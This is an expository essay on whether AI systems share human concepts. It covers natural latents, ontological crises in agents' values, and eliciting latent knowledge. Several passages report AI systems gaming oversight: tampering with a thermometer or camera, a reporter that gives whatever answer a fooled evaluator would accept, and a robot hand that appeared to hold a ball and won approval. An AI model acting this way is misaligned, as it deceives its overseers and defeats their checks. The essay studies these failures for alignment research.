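Researchers added new words to a language model, without changing the rest of it, to show that such words can work. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. Only the third is a machine concept, so most of the demonstration was about teaching human concepts to machines.

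Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any new concept in words they already have, but say the description could be too long to use. Someone who had no word for "house" could describe one each time, but would have trouble forming "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that people need them to understand the concepts. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's concepts without having words for them.

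Another objection is that a concept people can learn is not alien. Hewitt and colleagues call AlphaZero's concepts "alien, but learnable", which is coherent if "alien" only means that people did not already have them. By that standard, density is alien to a four-year-old, but children can learn it eventually, just as adults can learn a teachable machine concept. The new words might even help people learn, as Carey's placeholders do, by giving them a label they can attach meaning to later.

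Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that larger models will eventually share all our concepts. They expect the gap between machine and human concepts to widen as machines surpass people, since by definition we don't know how to do what we can't do. But better performance doesn't always require different concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without a better concept of multiplication, and some of AlphaZero's advantage comes from how many positions it can examine.

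### What would an unteachable concept look like?

The grandmaster study could not have found a concept that nobody can teach, because its method discarded candidates that a weaker network failed to learn. Such concepts could be among the discarded 97.6 percent, but many of those candidates may have been human concepts that the weaker network already had, or patterns that fitted only a single position.

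To establish that a concept is real but unteachable, researchers would first have to show that the system uses it. Schut and colleagues did something similar with known chess concepts. When they strengthened the direction representing a concept inside AlphaZero, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. Researchers would also have to show that a second network can learn the concept from examples and apply it to new cases. If it could not, the supposed concept might be an accident of the first network.

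People would then have to fail to learn the concept under good conditions. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time, four worked puzzles for each concept and no way to see how AlphaZero would respond to other moves. They got worse on two concepts, but with only four puzzles before and after, this could easily be chance. A convincing failure would require many more examples, several teaching methods and players who could learn equally complex human concepts from the same amount of teaching.

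Even then, researchers would have to find out why people failed. A rule that depends on 500 features at once might be too much for human memory, yet a mathematician could write it down and people could use a computer to check when it applied. They would then understand the rule without being able to use it unaided. The evidence for an unteachable concept would be much stronger if people could not predict where it applied even with a computer doing the calculations, while other networks still learned it easily. But people could hardly rule out that a better explanation would work, since they would have to search for it without understanding the concept.

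## When does an old concept survive in a better model?

A machine could have concepts that nobody can teach us and still keep all of ours. AlphaZero's network, for example, implied roughly the usual values for the chess pieces. Some researchers expect machines to move away from human concepts as they improve. Others defend the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that basic features of the world lead almost any capable learner to the same concepts. John Wentworth, its best-known defender, has worked with David Lorell on a theorem about when one agent's concept must be recoverable from another agent's model.

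### Reasons to expect drift

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo gives three arguments that advanced AI systems will form unfamiliar concepts:

1. There may be many ways to divide up the world, and people's choices depend on their needs and their brains. A visitor from another planet might not notice things that seem obvious to us.
2. There may be more useful concepts than ours. A system that has to answer hard scientific questions could invent new mathematics or physics to do it.
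3. The truth may be very different from the way people picture the world. If so, a system would move further from our concepts as its model became more accurate.

These arguments conflict, because a world that leaves the choice of concepts open can't also push every good learner towards one strange set. If the choice is open, superhuman learners should disagree with each other as well as with us, but if the world pushes them towards one set, they should disagree only with us.

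Learners might be slower to abandon old concepts that take less work to use. Nobody needs quantum mechanics to predict where a cannonball will land, and using it would make the calculation far longer. But Del Rivo points out that an advanced concept can save work by helping a learner recognize a new problem as a case of one already solved. He expects the amount of work to matter less as systems become more capable.

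Del Rivo expects some concepts to drift more than others. Everyday perceptual concepts, such as dog, table and round, are likely to be stable. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, he doubts that a more advanced one will improve on the features people use. Theoretical concepts are much less secure. We have replaced the ancient Greeks' physics but kept much the same concept of a dog. Del Rivo also describes specialised concepts, invented for a purpose. Nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn without the game of chess, and a machine could invent many such concepts for activities that people have never thought of.

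His argument about dogs assumes that the more advanced system is still trying to pick out what people call dogs. A system with another goal might have no use for the category. Fish is also a perceptual category, and zoologists gave it up. The history supports his view better for narrower categories. When zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, they still kept whales as a category.

### Olah's curve

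Chris Olah, who studies the inside of neural networks, has a conjecture about when the drift would begin. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes it as a curve showing how easily people can interpret models as they get stronger, but he stresses that this is his own reading of Olah's views.

The curve starts high because people can easily understand very simple models. It falls for somewhat larger models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions. It then rises as stronger models form clearer concepts. For example, Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until about human level. Beyond that, he thought the curve would fall again as models moved to concepts that were still crisp but "quite alien".

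Some evidence supports the rise that Olah predicted, but the final fall was a guess about systems that did not exist in 2019. AlphaZero offers a partial check. During its training, the probe for Stockfish's measure of threats worked better and then worse, as Olah's prediction would suggest. But this is only one example, and a failing probe doesn't prove that AlphaZero had lost the concept.

The curve also depends on who is interpreting the machine. Hubinger suspects that the fall would disappear, or at least level off, if the overseer were a person with amplified abilities. The machine's concepts would be just as far from ours, but the overseer could still follow them.

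### Alice, Bob and a container of gas

Even if a machine's concepts look unfamiliar, it may be possible to work ours out from them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when this must be so. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same environment, possibly with completely different latent variables. The theorem assumes two things about them:

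- **Agreement on observables.** There are two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and both agents give every combination of their values the same probability.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.

Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whichever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that someone could work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

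Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two small regions, some distance apart. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region alone, so temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region from those in the other, so temperature also mediates. If Bob has a quite different theory of gases that explains everything the two regions have in common, his theory must contain the temperature in some form.

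To prove this, suppose that Alice can work out her latent from either observable alone. Because Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, they are independent once we know its value. The value Alice gets from X₁ must then be independent of the value she gets from X₂. But these are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it cannot vary. So Bob's latent determines Alice's, along with anything else that can be worked out from either observable alone.

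Nothing weaker gives the guarantee. Bob could simply use X₁ as his latent, and it would mediate, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ must be enough to work out her latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must be enough too.

The translation may work in only one direction, because Bob's latent can contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't, and she may have no way to work it out. If both latents are natural, each agent can work out the other's.

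Wentworth and Lorell calculate how well the theorem holds when redundancy is only approximate. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is close to one half.

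The general bound is the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Here, this means that someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits. We can halve this bound because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

The majority does not mediate between the batches. If the first batch had 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, but we could not predict that from knowing only that heads were in the majority. The proof still works because it uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent, meaning that each batch reveals it. So an old concept can explain the world poorly and still be recoverable from a better model, provided that the better model explains the dependence between two things that each reveal the concept.

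### Temperature passes the test

The theorem can apply even when a scientific revision changes some predictions, as most do, because Alice and Bob only have to agree about two observables. Boerhaave's view implied that Black's mixture of water and mercury would settle at 125 degrees, while Black's implied 120, but both men expected objects left together in a room to come to the same thermometer reading. If the observables are the readings of two such objects, then either one gives the temperature. Any later theory that predicts these readings equally well, and explains why they match, must contain enough information to work out the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this kind of reasoning to check whether their concepts are likely to carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet.

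Two scales also count as equivalent under the theorem if we can convert one into the other. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer measure the same latent even if their 50-degree marks correspond to different temperatures. This supports Norsen's view that physicists kept one concept of temperature while they changed how they defined it.

The amount of heat in a pan of soup is not redundant, because you can't tell it from a spoonful without knowing how much soup is in the pan. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the concept will survive, and physicists did give up the idea that a body contains a definite amount of heat. But you can't tell the soup's internal energy from a spoonful either, and physicists have kept that concept. Without redundancy, some possible model will lack the concept, but the models that people or machines actually build may still contain it.

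Temperature would probably count as a theoretical concept in Del Rivo's division, and so be at risk. Whether a concept is redundant therefore seems to predict its survival better than whether we can perceive what it applies to.

### Fish, by shape and by DNA

Suppose X₁ is the front half of an animal, seen from outside, and X₂ is the back half. A New Yorker of 1818 who knew many animals by sight could have predicted which heads go with which tails about as well as a modern zoologist. Either half is usually enough to tell whether an animal is fish-shaped, counting whales and dolphins as fish-shaped. If someone who saw only one half would be right 99 times in 100, their uncertainty would be 0.081 bits. With exact mediation, anyone who knew the zoologist's latent would have an uncertainty of at most 0.16 bits about whether the animal was fish-shaped. That latent might be the species, which is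 certainly enough to tell.

New Yorkers who called whales fish may also have expected whales to have different insides than Mitchill did. The theorem does not guarantee that those expectations survive, because the two sides disagreed about the observables. The concept of a fish-shaped animal survived, and people lost only the wrong guesses about anatomy attached to it.

DNA is a harder case, because the people who formed the category of fish made no predictions about genomes at all. We can still ask what a learner would know if it modelled DNA well. Take the shark, salmon, lungfish, cow and whale again, and suppose that all five are equally common and that any long stretch of DNA identifies the species. Let X₁ and X₂ be two stretches from the same animal. The dependence between them is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Now compare some ways of sorting the animals into a group and the rest:

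| Group | Kind of group | Uncertainty about the group after reading one stretch | Dependence it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark, salmon, lungfish | fish in the ordinary sense | 0 | 1.35 bits |
| Lungfish, cow, whale | clade | 0 | 1.35 bits |
| Shark, lungfish, whale | arbitrary | 0 | 1.35 bits |
| Each species separately | natural latent | 0 | 0 |

The species is the natural latent, and every group of species is redundant. A learner that explained the dependence between the stretches would therefore know enough to pick out the fish, but also enough to pick out the arbitrary group. The theorem protects the category of fish, a clade and a random list of species equally.

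So the theorem cannot explain why biologists kept mammals as a formal group and dropped fish. They can all still recognise a fish, but they stopped using the group formally because others served their purposes better. A machine might drop it for the same reason, or because another grouping gave a shorter description. To recover our category from such a machine, someone would have to specify which species belong to it. A list would cover the species we know, but classifying a newly discovered one would require a rule, such as Lahti's.

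The guarantee for fish-shaped animals came from observations of bodies, so it would not apply to a learner that had learned only from DNA and made no predictions about bodies. That learner might still be able to identify an animal's species without being able to tell what the animal looked like.

### What if the predictions differ slightly?

The theorem still holds approximately if a concept is hard to read from one of the observables, or if a model explains most but not all of the dependence between them. This approximate result covers many ordinary concepts, since few have perfectly clear boundaries, but not cases where the agents' predictions are merely close.

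Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, gives a counterexample. Suppose a channel carries million-bit messages, where X₁ is the message sent and X₂ is the message received. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs random bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in 10¹⁵. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, but Bob's is empty because X₁ and X₂ are almost independent in his model.

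By a standard measure, the two agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart, because that much evidence could change either agent's mind. If Bob saw the first 50 bits arrive correctly, he would think the channel was about as likely to work as not. So two agents' concepts can differ enormously even when their predictions are close by this measure. This matters for superhuman learners, which by definition predict some things differently from us.

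One reader replied that we should want this result. A short report of a clever experiment can decide between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read it should then think about the brain in very different terms. Black's argument from a single mixture of water and mercury was similar.

Another reader thought that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each of the two theories and weigh up which theory was true, rather than form a single set for a mixture of them. This is a good reply to the example, because Alice and Bob would then both understand a working channel and a broken one, and would disagree only about which they had. It helps less when one agent has never thought of the other's theory, as Boerhaave had never thought of heat capacity.

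The post also considers possible repairs, such as using a stricter measure of how close two sets of predictions are, or choosing latents that change less when an agent learns something new. Wentworth and Lorell later added a proof that one such choice of latents always works to some extent, but they called the bound "mediocre" because it gets worse as the number of observables grows. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* states the theorem for particular strings of data and the shortest programs that produce them, instead of for probabilities. Two agents then need the same data rather than the same predictions. But a learner with better instruments than ours would have only part of its data in common with us.

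### The wider hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis goes further than the theorem, since it is a claim about what learners will actually do. Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence for it. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. Neural networks contain much that people can interpret, and different networks seem to form similar representations. The evidence from babies strongly supports the claim that people share concepts, but people also have similar brains, so other kinds of learners might not share those concepts. The evidence from networks has become less clear since 2024, because later studies found that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text form similar broad groups but not the same finer ones.

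One objection is that natural latents do not always exist. Suppose two people watch a coin toss and each misreports it one time in a hundred, independently of each other. Neither report is certain to be right, so the result of the toss is not exactly redundant, and no other variable can meet both conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting cases are nearly always approximate. The redundancy error for the coin toss is only 0.081 bits, so the approximate theorem is still useful, but it would be much less useful for something each observer could barely detect.

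A learner may also have no reason to represent a natural latent separately, even though its model contains the information. Wentworth and Lorell offer two replies, as intuitions rather than proofs. First, a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between the observables, so a learner that can pass on only a limited amount of information should tend to use it. This seems less persuasive for a machine with far more memory than ours. Second, a natural latent is the largest variable that every observable reveals, so a learner that must cope with missing or faulty inputs should tend to keep track of it. This reason would apply to a superhuman learner as much as to us, because even very good instruments fail.

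The theorem also assumes that the agents divide the world into the same observables. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind things separated in space or time. People and machines could probably agree on two regions of a gas or two halves of an animal, but the two observables are harder to specify for a concept such as justice.

Defenders of the hypothesis accept that translation might fail. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* allows that a person and a network could make similar predictions with totally different concepts, and no faithful way to map one set onto the other. Its author doesn't expect this, because even fairly primitive methods of looking inside networks have found concepts that are not totally alien.

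Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a translation exists. Bob might store the temperature of the gas in a scrambled form that would take centuries to decode, and his model would still meet all the theorem's conditions. Alice would know that her concept had survived somewhere in his model, but she could not use it to ask him how hot the gas was.

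## What happens to a value stated in a category that has been revised?

Suppose Alice had asked Bob to keep the gas at 20 degrees. He would have to find the temperature in his own model or, if the model contained nothing like it, work out what she would have wanted instead. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a similar example. An agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers replace its ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to model the world, with a quantum one in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The agent now understands the world better but may be unable to tell whether it is achieving its goal.

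The problem does not arise if the goal refers only to the agent's sensor readings, because those stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, works this way by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the room's temperature, not the thermometer reading, and an agent with only the reading as its goal may tamper with the thermometer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the agent's model of the world fixed and letting only its beliefs about the current situation change. This is a reasonable simplification, but it rules out an agent that makes scientific discoveries.

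### A longer corridor

De Blanc represents a goal as a utility function, which gives each state of the agent's model a number for how good it is. He assumes that the old and new models each have a finite number of states. For every action, a model gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and for every state it gives the probability of each sensor reading. His procedure has three steps:

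1. Find a map, φ, that translates each state of the new model into one or more states of the old one, with probabilities. Find a second map, φ⁻¹, that translates in the other direction.
2. Adjust both maps until each model can simulate the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would from the new model. The sensor readings should agree too.
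3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into.

He measures the errors in step 2 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

His example is an agent in a corridor. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one, but then it learns that there are five. De Blanc's program found this translation:

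| New square | Old square it translates into |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

In the old model, square 4 had a utility of 1 and the others had 0. Only new square 5 translates into old square 4, so the agent should go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

Goals about the middle of the corridor are less clear. If the agent had wanted to stand on old square 2, new square 2 would be worth 1 and new square 3 about 0.5. The translation also gets some predictions wrong. An agent that moves right from new square 3 arrives at new square 4. But using de Blanc's maps to make this prediction in the old model gives a 36 percent chance of square 4, a 50 percent chance of square 5 and a 14 percent chance of not moving. No translation could be perfect, because the old corridor takes three moves to cross and the new one takes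 four.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, his program settled on different maps from different starting points, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method also requires the agent's sensors and movements to stay the same, and it doesn't handle continuous quantities. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it "highly premature" to look for specific algorithms when changing ontologies raises so many philosophical problems. Another asked why he chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different answer if the two sets of probabilities swap places.

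The procedure has two further problems when applied to human values. It chooses the maps without considering the goal, so a difference that matters a great deal to someone gets no extra weight. It also requires the probabilities for each new state to add up to one, so it translates every new state into something in the old model, even if nothing there corresponds to it.

### Protecting fish and conserving caloric

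The effect of a revision on a goal depends on what happened to the category. Here are four invented rules, each stated in a category that science or children's learning has changed:

| Rule | What happened to the category | What the old goal settles |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the fish | Biologists dropped it, but its members remain | One answer for nearly every animal |
| Value jade | It split into two minerals | Several answers are possible |
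| Conserve caloric | Nothing corresponds to it | No answer, unless the rule had a further purpose |
| Protect living things | It widened to include plants | At least two answers are possible |

Learning Hennig's rule gives an agent no reason to stop protecting salmon. It can go on protecting the same animals as long as its new model still distinguishes them. Suppose the model recorded only whether an animal was a jawed vertebrate, and that sharks, salmon, lungfish, cows and whales were equally common. Three in five jawed vertebrates would then be fish. If the map reflected this, every jawed vertebrate would have a utility of 0.6, and the agent would protect a cow as carefully as a salmon. Animals such as lampreys would still be borderline, but the purpose of the rule protecting fish could help decide whether it covers them, as the purpose of the law could have done for whale oil in 1818.

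An agent told to value jade could value both minerals after learning of Damour's analysis, or only one. De Blanc's procedure would probably translate both into the old category and give both full value. This is a decision of the kind LaPorte describes for words, even though it may look neutral. It would suit someone who valued jade for its toughness but not someone who wanted the stone that the earliest Chinese carvers used. An agent that only has to look after a collection can put off the decision by keeping everything, but not if a fire leaves it time to save only one tray.

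*Ontology identification*, a page on the AI and rationality discussion forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem for an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible. When the agent learns about neutrons, it finds that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than usual. They form the same chemical bonds, and the original goal leaves open whether they count.

The rule about caloric is an example of what Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls a warrantless goal. His example is a system told to find the speaker's sister when the speaker has no sister. Replacing "caloric" with "energy" would make the rule impossible to break, because energy is always conserved. If the people who wrote the rule wanted warm houses, the agent should insulate them. It would get this answer from their purpose, since "caloric" doesn't refer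 to anything.

A literal-minded agent would keep valuing caloric even after learning that it almost certainly doesn't exist. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that caloric exists, and it is indifferent between all outcomes in a world without caloric. Its choices then depend entirely on that one chance, and it might let a house go cold to save caloric. LessWrong describes the same danger for an agent that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental, indivisible carbon atoms.

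The last rule might come from a child who thinks of living things as things that act. When she learns that plants are alive, she could include them because she meant to protect whatever was really alive, or leave them out because she had only animals in mind. If she wanted to protect things that can be hurt, she would need to know which living things can feel, and she can't learn that from the new category. De Blanc's procedure would probably leave plants out, because they behave more like the things she used to think of as not alive. Including plants would create new conflicts, such as whether to protect a cabbage from a caterpillar.

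### Translating, keeping or revising values

De Blanc thinks agents need a well-defined procedure for transferring their goals to a new model of the world. The LessWrong post *ontological crisis in humans* gives an example of what can happen without one. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house, with goals defined in terms of everyday objects. A prankster then replaces its model of the world with one based on modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function can't process a list of particles.

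If the change made an agent crash, people would notice. Pärnpuu reproduces a list of possible outcomes by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who thought the most dangerous was a lot of random error in the agent's goals, because people would find it hard to detect. If designers fixed the procedure in advance, they could check what the agent would value under a new model before they switched it on.

The main objection is that any such procedure also decides questions of value, often ones its designers never considered. LessWrong compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees, which have only some of the mental abilities of people. If an agent told to protect persons redefines "person" in terms of parts of the brain, it also decides whether chimpanzees count. The agent could ask its programmers about such cases. But LessWrong points out that if the agent's goal defined programmers as made of carbon atoms,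 and it can now find only quantum fields, it might no longer recognize a programmer.

Pärnpuu concludes that researchers should treat ontological crises as several problems that need different solutions. For example, physicists can state a law connecting heat to molecular motion, but pain may depend on different physical states in people and chimpanzees. The four rules support his conclusion, since a procedure that worked for fish could fail for caloric.

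A second position is that the things we value still exist when science describes them differently. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, a page on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Warm water is still warm after this discovery, just as a sock is still a sock after someone points out that it is only threads. On this view, people who despair because there is "really no such thing as heat" are assuming that only the basic ingredients of the universe can be valuable, which does not follow from physics. The page proposes that, by default, when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should value that too.

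A commenter on *ontological crisis in humans* similarly argues that people get their everyday picture of the world from the world itself, and make value judgements about that picture. These two processes connect the judgements to the world, however physicists describe it.

The heat example makes this look easier than it is. People before Black did not distinguish heat from temperature, so if they had valued "heat", they would have had to decide which of the two they cared about, and learning about particles would not have settled the question. Arbital accepts that some cases are more complicated, such as when someone values the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fires as a single thing. It also concedes that someone who stopped valuing warmth altogether would be just as consistent as someone who continued to value it. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, complains that writers usually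 choose examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want.

A third position is that people revise their values along with their concepts and that a good agent should do the same. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who loses her faith but keeps helping the poor, now for the common good, though she might give up other goals, such as going to church. The best argument for this position is that someone who learns how much chimpanzees' minds have in common with ours may come to care about chimpanzees more, and this may be an improvement. An agent that could only translate its old values might never improve in this way. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, goes further and argues that any AI capable of radical science would have to be open to changes in its values.

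An agent can change its theory and keep its goal. Physicists who gave up the caloric theory of heat could still want warm houses. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that revises its model of causes while one variable continues to represent its utility. However, the agent can probably always observe that variable, so its goal is close to the kind de Blanc rejected. An agent free to revise its values might revise them in ways its designers would consider much worse.

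People may not offer much of a model either. De Blanc hoped researchers would find out how people reinterpret their values when their ontology changes. *Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that people mostly don't have to. A believer who loses her faith still lives in a world of people and objects. When people learn physics, they keep their everyday ontology and use the physics when they need it, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. This fits the evidence that old concepts survive in educated adults. But according to the post, it is doubtful that this would work in a future where people could have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds, and there may be no principled way to translate our values at all.

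### Finding the diamond

Before an agent can carry a human goal into its own model, someone has to find what in the model corresponds to the human concept. This task, called ontology identification, may be harder than deciding how to treat carbon-14. The diamond example is meant to make the goal as simple as possible, since diamond has a precise chemical definition. But AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its sensor readings. Even if one of these programs contained a perfect simulation of the world, atom by atom, we would have no general way to find the diamonds in it. If we rewarded the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds, it could put pictures in front of its camera.

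One proposal on LessWrong is to restrict the agent to models written in a language that lets people look up each model's categories. This would work only if the best such model contained a category close to "diamond", which nobody has shown. According to LessWrong, the problem would probably arise long before a machine discovers new physics, because a machine could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds through further computation alone.

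In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how to train a machine to report what it knows. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera would show after various actions, and people judge which result looks best. But some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict the picture correctly, the system would have to represent the tampering in some way.

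They therefore want to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases in which people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- A direct translator finds the answer in the system's own model. If the model lists what is at every point in space, the translator searches the list for the diamond.
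- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. It gives the wrong answer whenever the video would fool the person.

Choosing the simpler reporter may not get us the direct translator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulating a person takes a million lines of code, while translating takes a thousand lines for a simple system and ten million for an advanced one. The simpler reporter would then be honest for the simple system but would only simulate a person for the advanced one. Christiano and colleagues consider several other ways of favouring the translator and find possible counterexamples to each. They worry least about machines that replace our physics with a deeper theory, and much more about machines that think in messy ways people would not recognise as concepts.

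Even a perfect translator would leave some of the four rules unsettled. It could report the composition of every stone in a collection without telling us whether to value both kinds of jade. Christiano and colleagues also expect every human concept to correspond to something in the machine's model, which is plausible for the location of a diamond but false for caloric.

### Lacking a concept and not acting on it

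An agent might sell the jade it was told to keep because it has no concept of jade, or because it knows what jade is and sells it anyway. Only the first case is an ontological mismatch, meaning that the agent's ontology has no counterpart to one of our concepts. The system that guards the diamond may represent the theft accurately, and so have no such mismatch, even if its reporter outputs "the diamond is safe."

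In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that removing the mismatch would not guarantee honesty. They assume that the agent and the real world have exactly the same variables, and that people train the agent only by judging its answers. Suppose those judgements are always correct during training but would sometimes be wrong elsewhere. If the training method has no preference between equally capable agents, it may produce one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will do this. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that examine an agent's internal workings.

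Friedl and colleagues add that a mismatch could make even honesty hard to define. A modern chemist could not honestly give a number for how much caloric is in a kettle.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method for drawing out what a model already knows without human labels. On one task, people were right about 60 percent of the time, while the method reached 80 percent, as good as training on correct labels. The method failed on a task designed to be impossible for it, in which models had to pick the better of two poems and any poem that mentioned the sun counted as better. A language model surely has a concept of the sun, but it had no way of knowing that the researchers wanted poems judged by it. So an agent may have a concept and be willing to act on it, but not realise that it is the relevant one.

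We can sometimes tell these failures apart by asking the agent to sort examples. If it correctly identifies stones that a laboratory has tested, it has the concept of jade. If it still goes on selling jade, more examples won't help, though a clearer instruction might. Sorting is less informative when nobody can check the right answer, because an agent that only simulates our judgements would agree with us too.

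*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that don't report all the relevant information they have. During training, developers would tell a model how good its evaluator was, using a range of evaluators from weak to strong. When using the model, they would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The proposal depends on the model correctly extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any used in training, and it doesn't give the model a concept it lacks.

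### Repairing concepts

Other recent proposals deal with people and machines that understand a concept differently. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes someone who asks an AI system to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bolder shapes and less text. If the person then asks for a "less childish" poster, the system might change the colours and leave all the text.

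They suggest that the system should first show the person how it has interpreted the request. It would list the attributes it considers relevant, the value it prefers for each, how they depend on each other, and which matter most. The person could then correct the list, for example by adding "amount of text" or putting readability above novelty. An agent told to value jade could similarly ask whether toughness, colour or mineral composition mattered most, and the answer would settle many cases that the rule leaves open.

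Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework from earlier research, more than 200 hours of discussion, and examples from education, creative coding and writing. They present it as a theory and a set of design principles, not as the result of a trial with users. They don't assume that the interpretation a system displays reflects its internal workings, so a person could correct the displayed interpretation without changing the one that produces the posters.

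In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) try to infer people's values from their ratings. They treat a person's ontology as a set of features. To get the value of an outcome, they multiply the amount of each feature by how much the person likes it, then sum the results. The ratings depend on what people believe they have seen. In an earlier experiment, people watching a video approved of a robot hand that appeared to hold a ball but was only in front of it. If the developers had known what the viewers believed, they could have treated the approval as a reason to reward holding the ball.

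If someone gives a score of 2 to a tray with one piece of nephrite and one of jadeite, they might value each piece at 1, or the nephrite at 2 and the jadeite at nothing. Their score for a second tray, with two pieces of nephrite and one of jadeite, would show which. A score of 3 would mean they value each piece at 1, and a score of 4 would mean they value only the nephrite. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, ratings determine a person's values if the combinations of features the person believes they are seeing vary enough.

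A machine's features can differ from a person's, as long as the machine can calculate each human feature as a weighted sum of its own, in a way that fits what the person believes. The amount of jade, for example, is the amount of nephrite plus the amount of jadeite. Lang and Forré suggest taking the machine's features from large pretrained models, but their paper is theoretical and they call this proposal preliminary. The method recovers only the values that a person already has. Someone who has never distinguished the two minerals would rate both as jade. To find out whether they would value them differently, we would have to explain Damour's analysis and ask again.
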